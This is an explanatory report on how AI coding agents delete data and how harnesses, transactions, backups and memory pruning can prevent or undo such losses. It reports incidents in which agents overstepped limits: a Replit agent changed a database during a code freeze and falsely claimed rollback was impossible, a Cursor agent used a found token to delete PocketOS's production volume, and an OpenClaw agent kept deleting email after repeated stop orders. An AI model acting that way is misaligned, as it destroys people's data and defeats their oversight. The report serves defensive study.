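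The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. In the test, the agent saw the first unmet requirement after each submission, so it knew something was wrong. A wrong deletion at work may go unnoticed for weeks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark the team did not design, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also cannot restore anything outside the workspace folder. In the `orders_test` session, it could restore files in that folder, but not the stopped worker or a database on the company's server.

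*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent should remember after a rollback. Its system restores the environment and the context, but keeps a separate memory of the goal, general facts about the environment, past attempts and the reason for the last failure. This memory leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. For example, "the export needs 12 GB of free space" remains useful, but "the export is in the temporary folder" may no longer be true.

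The agent can request a rollback but can't carry one out. A reviewing model decides whether to roll back, and a selector then chooses the point to return to. This is a sensible precaution because a rollback can itself destroy good work.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. With each of three models, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full system succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.4% for rollback without the memory and 70.5% for the memory without rollback. Rollback doesn't always improve results, since an older rollback method succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an agent with no recovery method.

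### Preparing the undo before the deletion

Other systems prepare or check a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. In *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), the harness saves a file's contents and properties before overwriting or deleting it, and a user can then restore the file with a command. The agent cannot alter these copies. By default, the system keeps at most 100 of them, each for up to 30 days.

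Fokou's evaluation consists of 280 harmful actions, of which the default version blocked 98.9%. One of the three that got through deleted a file in the shared temporary directory, an action the reviewing model had rated low-risk. The saved copies exist for this kind of mistake, but the paper doesn't measure how often restoring a file works.

The limit of 100 copies could also be too low for cleanup. If each deleted file counts as one copy, an agent that removes thousands of files one by one will push out the earliest copies within seconds. The system may also fail to save files that a script deletes because, according to Fokou, it checks the command that starts the script but not the script's contents.

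L3M, a harness from Amazon, decides which actions need review based on whether they can be undone. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes four undo classes: read-only, reversible, "agent-reversible" and irreversible. An action is agent-reversible if the harness can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the effect. The harness determines each tool's class from the kinds of access the tool uses. Before a file tool writes, the harness saves the old contents in Git's storage, and a user can later rewind the agent and its files to an earlier turn.

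An agent can use "tame" tools without asking. The harness can undo the effects of some of these tools but not others, such as one that sends code to a server that a person has approved in advance. A designer who uses this scheme for cleanup should distinguish between the two kinds, since limiting where an agent can act doesn't restore what it deletes.

Eisenach and colleagues prove mathematically that the undo restores a file's exact earlier contents, provided that Git's storage returns what the harness put in. This is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it covers only the harness's own file tools. The saved contents also disappear when Git clears out old data, and the undo cannot recall anything that has left the machine.

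POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system, blocks any action it cannot find a way to undo, but it does not restore anything itself. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed, and each method gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating action loses points for what it fails to recover, and an irreversible effect scores 0. If the undo takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them. It blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

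Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, it rose from 0.351 to 0.462, but for gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. They caution that these scores don't measure prevented harm. Blocking is a problem when the customer wants something irreversible, and it is also a problem in cleanup, because somebody eventually has to erase the data.

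Systems with any kind of undo are still unusual in research. In their survey of agents that retain information between sessions, Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover three different things:

- Internal-state rollback restores a fact or summary in the agent's memory.
- Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished job.
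- External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Ding and colleagues think the total probably overstates how many works offer external-effect rollback, the kind that matters most for a dropped database. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a full census. They also counted publications, so the 6% doesn't measure how many commercial products have an undo feature.

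### Does good undo make approval unnecessary?

Eisenach and colleagues argue that an agent should act freely wherever the harness can recover, because human attention is the one resource that more computing power doesn't increase. This is convincing for the temporary folder, since if the folder stays in quarantine for a week, asking the developer is more disruptive than the mistake it might prevent. But four problems limit how far the argument extends.

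Other people or programs may act on a deletion before anyone reverses it, and restoring the data doesn't undo those actions. Suppose a worker process emails a customer after each order, and the agent wrongly deletes the list of emails already sent. The worker treats the missing list as empty and emails everyone again. Restoring the list prevents further duplicates but can't recall the ones already sent. If an administrator instead restores an older version of the list, the worker may repeat every email sent since that version was saved.

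New work may also depend on the deletion. If a colleague creates a new `orders_test` on Tuesday, restoring Monday's database under the same name would destroy a day of their work. The administrator can restore the old database under another name and let the two people compare them. This takes longer as time passes, so a deletion that is easy to undo in the first hour may be one that people can only compensate for a week later.

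The agent may be able to delete the copies that make its deletions reversible. An agent looking for disk space will find that the quarantine folder is one of the largest on the machine and full of files that nobody uses. The command `git gc --prune=now`, which tidies a repository, permanently removes old versions that nothing refers to any longer. The harness should therefore keep the copies under an account that the agent can't use. L3M normally keeps its records out of the agent's reach, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an unrestricted shell could change its own permissions unless the review of that command stopped it.

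Finally, people may take more risks when they think they can undo a mistake. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, though later researchers have disputed the size of the effect. A developer who trusts the quarantine folder may likewise stop reading the list of deletions. If the undo recovers 90% of each loss, wrong deletions would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. Such a large increase seems unlikely for files, but an untested undo may recover far less than 90%.

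An agent can reasonably delete data without approval if the harness has made a copy that the agent can't change or delete, somebody has tested the restore, and nobody else is likely to rely on the missing data before the mistake is noticed. The temporary folder and the notes can easily meet these conditions. But `orders_test` may not, because a colleague plans to show it to a customer tomorrow, and restoring it after the meeting would be too late.

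Quarantine and soft delete postpone permanent deletion but don't prevent it. When the retention period ends, a scheduled job erases the data, usually without asking anyone. For a shared database, the harness could send the owner the database's name, size and date of last use a few days beforehand, and keep the data if the owner objects. An owner who doesn't reply may be on holiday, so if the data exists nowhere else, the safer default is to keep it until they answer.

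## Protecting and restoring databases

If the developer no longer wants `orders_test`, the harness can rename it, block its logins and wait a week before deleting it. That doesn't help when an agent deletes the wrong 500 rows from a database that people still use. The database can undo the deletion until the agent commits it. After that, the developer needs a backup to recover the rows.

### What a transaction can undo

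A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. The agent opens it with `BEGIN`, makes its changes, and ends it with `COMMIT`, which makes them permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which discards them. If the connection breaks before the commit, the database discards the changes automatically.

| Change | Undo before commit | Undo after commit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rows | `ROLLBACK` | Backup |
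| Drop a table in PostgreSQL | `ROLLBACK` | Backup |
| Drop a table in MySQL, another database program | None, because MySQL commits at once | Backup |
| Drop a whole database in PostgreSQL | None, because the command refuses to run inside a transaction | Backup |
| Delete the storage volume | None, because the command goes to the cloud provider | Copy outside the volume |

The storage volume is the disk, or part of a disk, that holds the database's files. Deleting the volume removes the database program's logs as well as the data, so the program has nothing to recover from.

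A rollback also covers only the database, so it can't recall an email that the same script has sent.

An agent can also lose the protection of a transaction by splitting it across shell commands, because many harnesses open a new database connection for each command. If the agent sends `BEGIN` in one command and `DELETE` in the next, the empty transaction ends when the first connection closes. The `DELETE` then runs on a new connection, where PostgreSQL's standard client commits every statement immediately. The whole transaction therefore has to run in one session.

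### Deleting the test orders safely

Suppose the developer wants to keep `orders_test` but remove the 500 test orders. The copy also contains 80,000 orders from the shop's real database, and the agent has marked its own orders with the label `agent_test`. A safe deletion could go like this:

1. The harness confirms the environment by comparing the server's address and the database's internal ID with the ownership record.
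2. Using a login that can only read, it counts the orders with the label. The answer should be 500.
3. It switches to a login that can change `orders_test` and no other database. Because this is a new connection, it repeats the first check.
4. It opens a transaction and runs the deletion, and the database reports how many rows it removed.
5. It compares the counts. The database should have removed 500 orders and kept 80,000.
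6. It commits if every number matches. Otherwise it rolls back and tells the developer.

The first check would have prevented an accident that Prisma, a maker of database tools, describes. A user asked an agent to change one field, and it deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production (live) database. Prisma also points out that a tool's error message may include the option that skips its warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to get the command to succeed is likely to add that option.

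If the agent labeled the wrong orders, the counts will still match, but the database will delete 500 rows that the developer needed. The harness can catch this by comparing order numbers with a list it saved when the agent sent the test orders. It should also count rows in related tables, because deleting an order may automatically delete its payments and delivery notes.

The login in step 3 is a task account of the kind described in "Identifying the files and processes the agent created". By default, PostgreSQL lets any login connect to any database on the server, so the administrator should revoke that permission for the real orders database.

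An open transaction also locks the rows it has changed. If the harness needs to ask a person who may take hours to answer, it should roll back the transaction before asking and run the procedure again after the answer.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, an app-hosting company, deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, even though its user had told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

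LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts, including the agent's admission that it ran `npm run db:push` without asking. Developers commonly use this command to make a database's structure match their code. At the time, development and production on Replit shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. SaaStr complains that nobody could enforce a true code freeze on Replit. A read-only login would have enforced one for the database, at least, because the database would have rejected the command.

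The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent may have invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. Either explanation is a reason to check the provider's documentation or ask its staff before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the deletion as having no rollback, which Lemkin's posts contradict.

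Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its restore system, giving the agent access to the documentation and adding a planning-only mode. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the agent can no longer modify a production database directly. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the production one, including deletions of tables and columns. If the agent removes a `phone` column that looks unused from the development database, publishing the app can delete every customer's phone number. Replit offers a temporary copy of the production system for testing such changes first.

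Rolling the app back may not restore the phone numbers, even if the user expects it to. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves databases alone by default, and that the user has to restore a production database separately.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

A backup is of little use if the command that deletes the database can also delete the backup. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes how, on 26 February 2026, Claude Code removed the database, network and servers of DataTalks.Club, the course site he runs, along with every snapshot he could see.

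Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course site to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and his was on his old computer. On his new computer, Terraform had no record of the existing resources, so it began building duplicates.

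Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Claude began removing them one at a time with AWS commands. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Without his noticing, Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it proceed. Because the old state file listed the real course site, Terraform destroyed the site.

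Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the database would have survived if the agent had not also mistakenly swapped the state files. A state file is a kind of ownership record, and here the agent could replace it. If the harness had kept its own list of what Terraform built that evening, it could have blocked the agent from destroying a database that wasn't on the list.

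The database held 2.5 years of student work. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that didn't appear in his console. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev couldn't have known beforehand that AWS would have this copy.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and agents no longer run his Terraform commands. He has also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he admits that someone can still switch it off from the command line. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him about the incident, he discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. An agent without access to the backup account can't delete its contents, whichever command it tries.

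The shop could give a backup service a read-only login to the orders database and have it write copies to a separate cloud account. Neither the agent nor the developer's everyday login should have access to that account. Many storage services can also block anyone, even an administrator, from deleting a copy before a fixed date, which protects the copies if a password is stolen or misused.

A replica, a second copy of a database that follows every change to the first, keeps a service running when a machine breaks. It can't replace a backup, because it also copies a `DELETE` within seconds. In 2024, Google mistakenly deleted the data of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion. The fund had copies across Google Cloud, but only a backup with another company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). A copy elsewhere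 also helps when a provider locks a customer out, as Google did to Railway, a cloud-hosting company, in May 2026.

### Restoring to a chosen moment

If the shop backs up once a day and takes 240 orders a day, an accident at a random moment loses 120 orders on average. Point-in-time recovery can reduce the loss to a few orders or none. The database records every change in a log, and a separate program copies the log to other storage. To undo a deletion at 14:05:10, an administrator restores last night's backup and replays the log up to 14:05:09.

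Railway offers this for PostgreSQL databases and stores the logs in a private storage area. When a customer restores an ordinary backup, Railway puts the data on a new volume and keeps the old one, so the customer can switch back if the backup turns out to be worse. But restoring a backup removes any newer backups. An administrator who is unsure which backup is good should copy the newer ones elsewhere first, or start with the newest.

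A database branch is a version of a database that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. A developer can let an agent try a deletion on a branch and then check what remains. According to Neon, which provides Replit's production databases, Replit uses branches to show users an earlier version of an app with its matching data before they decide whether to restore it. A branch depends on the same storage as the original, so it doesn't replace a backup stored elsewhere. A branch of a production database also contains real customers' details, which the agent may not need to see.

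### Backups that nobody had tested

People also delete the wrong database. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was repairing a replica that had fallen behind. The repair required an empty data folder, but the engineer wiped the folder on the primary server instead of the one on the replica. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) says the engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

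GitLab had several ways to copy its data, and almost all of them failed:

- The daily backup had been producing nothing because it used an old version of the backup program. The mail server rejected the error messages, so nobody saw them.
- The engineers had already wiped the replica as part of the repair.
- Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the team assumed the other backups were enough.
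- A snapshot was about six hours old. An engineer had happened to make it that afternoon for a test.

GitLab restored the database from that last snapshot. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours, and the company permanently lost about six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. According to the post-mortem, the tests were missing because nobody was responsible for them. GitLab then set out to automate restore tests, take hourly snapshots, make it clearer on screen which server an engineer was using, and name an owner for the safety of its data.

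The GitLab engineer confused two servers, much as an agent can confuse two databases, so requiring a person to type the command would not have prevented the accident. GitLab chose to put more effort into recovery than into forbidding commands, because making `rm` safer doesn't help when a disk fails.

A restore drill tests a backup by restoring it and checking the result. Grigorev automated his drill. Each night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the program stops the new database, so that he pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous night's copy.

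The drill should also check the number the query returns. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway's staff told a customer, mycal2, that every backup held an empty database because the data had been deleted before the oldest backup was made. A row count on such a backup runs without error and returns zero. If the program treated that as a pass, it would delete the previous night's copy, perhaps the last good one. The harness could keep the old copy whenever the count falls by more than, say, 5%.

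### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The agent was working in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

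1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
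4. It sent one request, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume disappeared, along with the production database and the backups attached to it. This took nine seconds.

The agent wrote in its "confession" that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, but such explanations are weak evidence of what happened (see "Keeping a record the agent cannot erase").

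The newest backup Crane could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says the recovery took up to an hour.

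Accounts conflict on whether all the data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained after Railway's recovery, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware says the recovery was apparently complete.

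The dates explain most of the conflict. Crane wrote his post on Saturday, when he was running on the old backup and three months of bookings were missing. The Deep Dive's account gives a gap of the same length, which probably comes from that post. The 30-hour figure also matches the time that had passed when Crane wrote, and Railway didn't restore the data until Sunday. Most likely, PocketOS recovered the data it had on Friday afternoon but lost about two days of normal work. It would still have had to merge in any bookings its customers entered into the old backup over the weekend.

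It is less clear which copy Railway used to restore the data. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, as Railway's documentation warned. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The Deep Dive reports that Railway used the off-site copies. Either way, Crane couldn't restore the data without Railway's staff.

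Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway changed the API to wait 48 hours too, and it now also delays deleting the backups. It promised to make each token's reach clearer when a customer creates one.

These changes protect against only some deletions. When docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same help, a reply said the PocketOS safeguards didn't apply. That user had deleted tables inside the database, and the volume still existed. Another reply, to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*, says that the 48 hours cover a deleted volume but not a wiped one, and that customers have to turn on backups themselves. The 48 hours can also pass before anyone notices the deletion, for example if an agent deletes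 a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning.

### Who was responsible

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He had paid for a leading model and written safety rules for the project, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but none of this stopped the agent. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the command should enforce the limits. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib quotes no response from either.

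Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also faults PocketOS for letting the agent work with access to production. Crane's account doesn't quite support this, since he had given the agent a task in staging and it found the production access by itself. But PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it. One reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, makes the same criticism.

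Crane answers that Railway never warned him what the token could do and that its tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab disputes the second claim, saying that Railway offers tokens for a single project and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway made the broadest token the easiest to create. Even a project token might have been too broad, because managing web addresses doesn't require permission to delete volumes.

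The agent, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway could each have prevented some or all of the harm. The agent could have asked before deleting anything, and Cursor could have blocked a command containing `volumeDelete`. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company, which would have protected it from Railway's mistakes as well as the agent's. Railway's failure seems the most serious, because its dashboard already delayed deletions, and extending that delay to the API protected every customer at once.

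Grigorev, by contrast, blames himself. He had ignored Claude's advice to separate the projects and, unlike Crane, had a chance to object, because he saw the plan to run `terraform destroy` before it happened.

### Recovering after a wrong deletion

Restoring a missing database too hastily can overwrite data that was still recoverable. The first step is to stop the agent, including its background processes and scheduled runs. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to carry on and may make things worse while trying to repair it. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't manage the recovery.

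Next, the administrator revokes every credential the agent could have used, including tokens in files it could read. In PostgreSQL, changing a password doesn't close open connections, so the administrator has to end those separately.

The third step is to preserve the disks and logs. The administrator should snapshot what remains, save the agent's transcript and the provider's activity log, and record the time of the deletion. PostgreSQL leaves deleted rows on disk until a routine cleanup clears them, so a specialist may recover some if the server stops soon enough. The administrator should also stop any job that removes old backups, or it may replace the last good copy with an empty one, and should call the provider, since both AWS and Railway found copies that their customers couldn't see.

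The administrator then restores the backup to a new database and leaves the damaged one unchanged. Before customers use the new database, someone should compare row counts with the last known figures, look at the most recent records and test the application. The copy must not contact outside systems during these tests. GitLab had removed webhooks (automatic messages to other systems) from its staging copies so that they wouldn't send any by accident. To finish the restoration, its engineers had to recover the webhooks from a separate copy.

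The last step is to reconcile the restored data with records in other systems. Suppose the shop restores a backup from 02:00 after a deletion at 14:00. Its payment company lists 120 payments made between those times, but the restored database contains none of them. The shop can rebuild the orders from the payment list and the confirmation emails, matching them by payment number so that nobody pays twice. While Crane was running on the old backup, Stripe kept billing newer customers who were missing from his database.

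New records can also reuse the numbers of lost ones. If the last order before the deletion was number 80,620 and the restored database stops at 80,500, the next customer will receive number 80,501, which already appears on someone else's receipt. GitLab avoided this by increasing all its counters by 100,000 before reopening the site.

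## Pruning the agent's own memory

The last leftovers in the `orders_test` session are the three saved notes. They take up less than a kilobyte, but a later session may rely on them to decide whether to delete the database copy. The agent may rely on its working history for such decisions too. If the wrong sentence is removed from either, the agent can delete something the developer told it to keep.

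### Two stores that both fill up

The working history is the text the model reads at each step, and it has to fit in the context window. Harnesses measure its length in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word and are unrelated to access tokens. The harness may keep a full transcript on disk, but the model sees only what is in the window unless it opens the file.

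Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of saved notes. Users write instructions, such as coding standards, in CLAUDE.md files. Claude also writes its own notes when it judges that something will be useful later, and lists them in an index. Only the first part of the index loads automatically, so Claude may never read a note listed further down.

The working history needs pruning because it has a size limit and costs money to process. The harness sends the whole history with every call, so 100 calls with a 150,000-token history use 15 million input tokens, although providers usually charge less for text that has not changed. Saved notes are cheaper to keep, but they go out of date. *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) reports that stale details and contradictions build up over many sessions and confuse the model. If one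 note places the test database on the old server and another places it on the new one, the agent may connect to either.

### Clearing tool results and summarising the rest

The method that uses the least computation removes old tool results, the output of commands the agent ran earlier. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that needs no model. This version keeps the latest exchange and the most recent tool output, up to 40,000 tokens by default. For older results, it keeps the command but replaces the output with a placeholder. On a test of replicating research papers, agents did about as well with this method as without it.

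Most old output is useless, such as the 300th line of an installation log. But suppose again that the agent failed to create `orders_test` because a colleague already had a database with that name. Clearing tool results removes the error message but keeps the command `CREATE DATABASE orders_test`, so the history now looks as if the agent created the database.

Compaction usually starts when the history fills 90–95% of the context window. It removes more, because the agent has to continue from a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that the agent then spends extra time and tokens rediscovering what the summary left out.

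Agents can often finish their work despite compaction. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long research and programming tasks and forced compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when compaction came earliest, and about 0.60 when it came later.

The summaries were much worse at keeping rules. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or deriving its code from the original. The first message stated these three rules, and the harness told the model to preserve constraints when summarising. The first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone repeats it.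 Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Some of the rise over time may reflect which models summarised most often.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. The team suspects that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. The agent can also find a requirement again from its traces in the code, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch `payments_test`" may exist only in the conversation.

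Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted instructions into long histories, and the summaries kept only 17% of those instructions on average. That figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday coding, because they mostly tested small open models and the instructions had little to do with the surrounding conversations. Retention reached about 90% in one set of 10,000-token histories and fell as the histories grew.

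Users can help a little by saying that a rule is important. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% in one combination of model and prompt, but only from 36.3% to 37.1% in another.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts are reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

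The agent began to clear out old emails in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed the processes there.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. In the screenshot, the agent labels one command as trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Mail services usually hold trashed messages for a few weeks,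 so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Yue's explanation, that the agent lost her original instruction, is plausible but unconfirmed. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and said she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. The harness may not have delivered them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have ignored them. In either case, a stop button that makes the harness end the run without involving the model would have worked.

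Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it had not (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

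Researchers disagree about why agents break instructions in long sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes it to compaction deleting the instruction, while a study by Gamage that it cites points to the model paying less attention to each part of a long text. The inbox test supports the first explanation, since no session went wrong before compaction. But 13 sessions still went wrong after a reminder, so deletion isn't the whole cause.

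After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and said it had saved a hard rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Compaction is less likely to remove a saved note than a chat message, but the model can still ignore the note, and a later cleanup of the notes can delete it.

### Letting a model choose what to trim

A rule based on age can't distinguish a useless log from the only copy of a web address. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-GC*, describe a system at the social-shopping company Xiaohongshu in which a second model, the planner, decides what to trim. The name refers to garbage collection, which in programming means automatically freeing memory that a program no longer uses. The system works as follows:

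1. The harness gives each user request and each tool result an ID.
2. The planner reads a copy of the history and proposes an action for anything it thinks can go. It can fold an item, which moves the exact text to a separate file and leaves a pointer. It can mask an item, which keeps the beginning and end but cuts the middle, or prune it, which removes it from view with no guarantee of recovery.
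3. The harness tries the plan on a copy, rejects invalid changes and any that affect the latest request, and estimates the saving.
4. At a break between turns, it replaces the live history if the saving justifies doing so.

The last step is necessary because changing the history also loses the discount for unchanged text. The benefit of a trim is roughly

N × (C − C′) − B − P

where N is the number of calls still to come, C and C′ are the costs of one call before and after the trim, B is the one-off cost of losing the discount, and P is the cost of the planner. With invented figures, suppose that a trim saves $0.02 per call, B is $0.30 and P is $0.10. The trim breaks even after 20 calls, so an agent with ten calls left would lose $0.20. In practice, Hao and colleagues found that trimming at once pays off when it removes more than about 30% of the history.

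To test the system, they took real sessions, stopped each one partway, and trimmed the history. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the trimmed version still held every detail that the rest of the real session used. These are some of the results for 332 sessions:

| Method | History removed | Sessions that kept every needed detail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete tool results | 47.8% | 77.7% |
| Fold the oldest turns | 40.2% | 87.5% |
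| Self-GC with three different planners | 31.0–34.0% | 91.3–94.6% |

Self-GC kept everything needed in 28 of 33 especially demanding sessions, while the fixed rules did so in 18 to 23. But Self-GC also removed less in both tests. A more cautious fixed rule that removed only a third of the history might have done nearly as well, and Hao and colleagues didn't test one.

In live use, accounts with Self-GC sent 10–15% fewer tokens to the main model, though this figure leaves out what the planner itself used.

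*LLMs Take Out the Agent's Trash*, a news summary of the work, points out that the test measured whether details survived, not whether the agent produced good output from the trimmed history. The test may also miss lost prohibitions. If the agent obeyed a prohibition in the real session and the user never mentioned it again, the rest of the session may contain nothing to show that the trimmed history left it out.

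To protect such instructions, Hao and colleagues tell the planner never to remove policies or user corrections that may still apply. In one session, a user had repeatedly warned the agent not to replace a table header. Folding the oldest turns hid the warning behind a summary, while Self-GC kept it visible. However, the planner doesn't always follow its instructions. Depending on the model, 12 to 25 of about 330 plans would have trimmed the latest request if the harness hadn't blocked the change.

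### Rewriting saved notes in the background

Claude Code's Auto Dream condenses saved notes, roughly as compaction condenses the working history. Sawers reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic's guide to Claude's memory doesn't mention the feature, so the details below come from outside developers.

According to *How Claude Dreams*, a developer's analysis, Claude Code starts a separate agent that reads transcripts of past sessions. This agent merges scattered notes, removes duplicates, corrects errors and writes the result back to disk. The user sees nothing unless they open the list of background tasks.

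*cc-janitor*, a free tool for managing Claude Code's files, cites user complaints that Auto Dream silently deletes useful notes and leaves no record of its changes. Its developer says the feature also has no rollback. He has an interest in stressing these faults because his tool exists partly to address them. The complaints don't show how often the faults occur.

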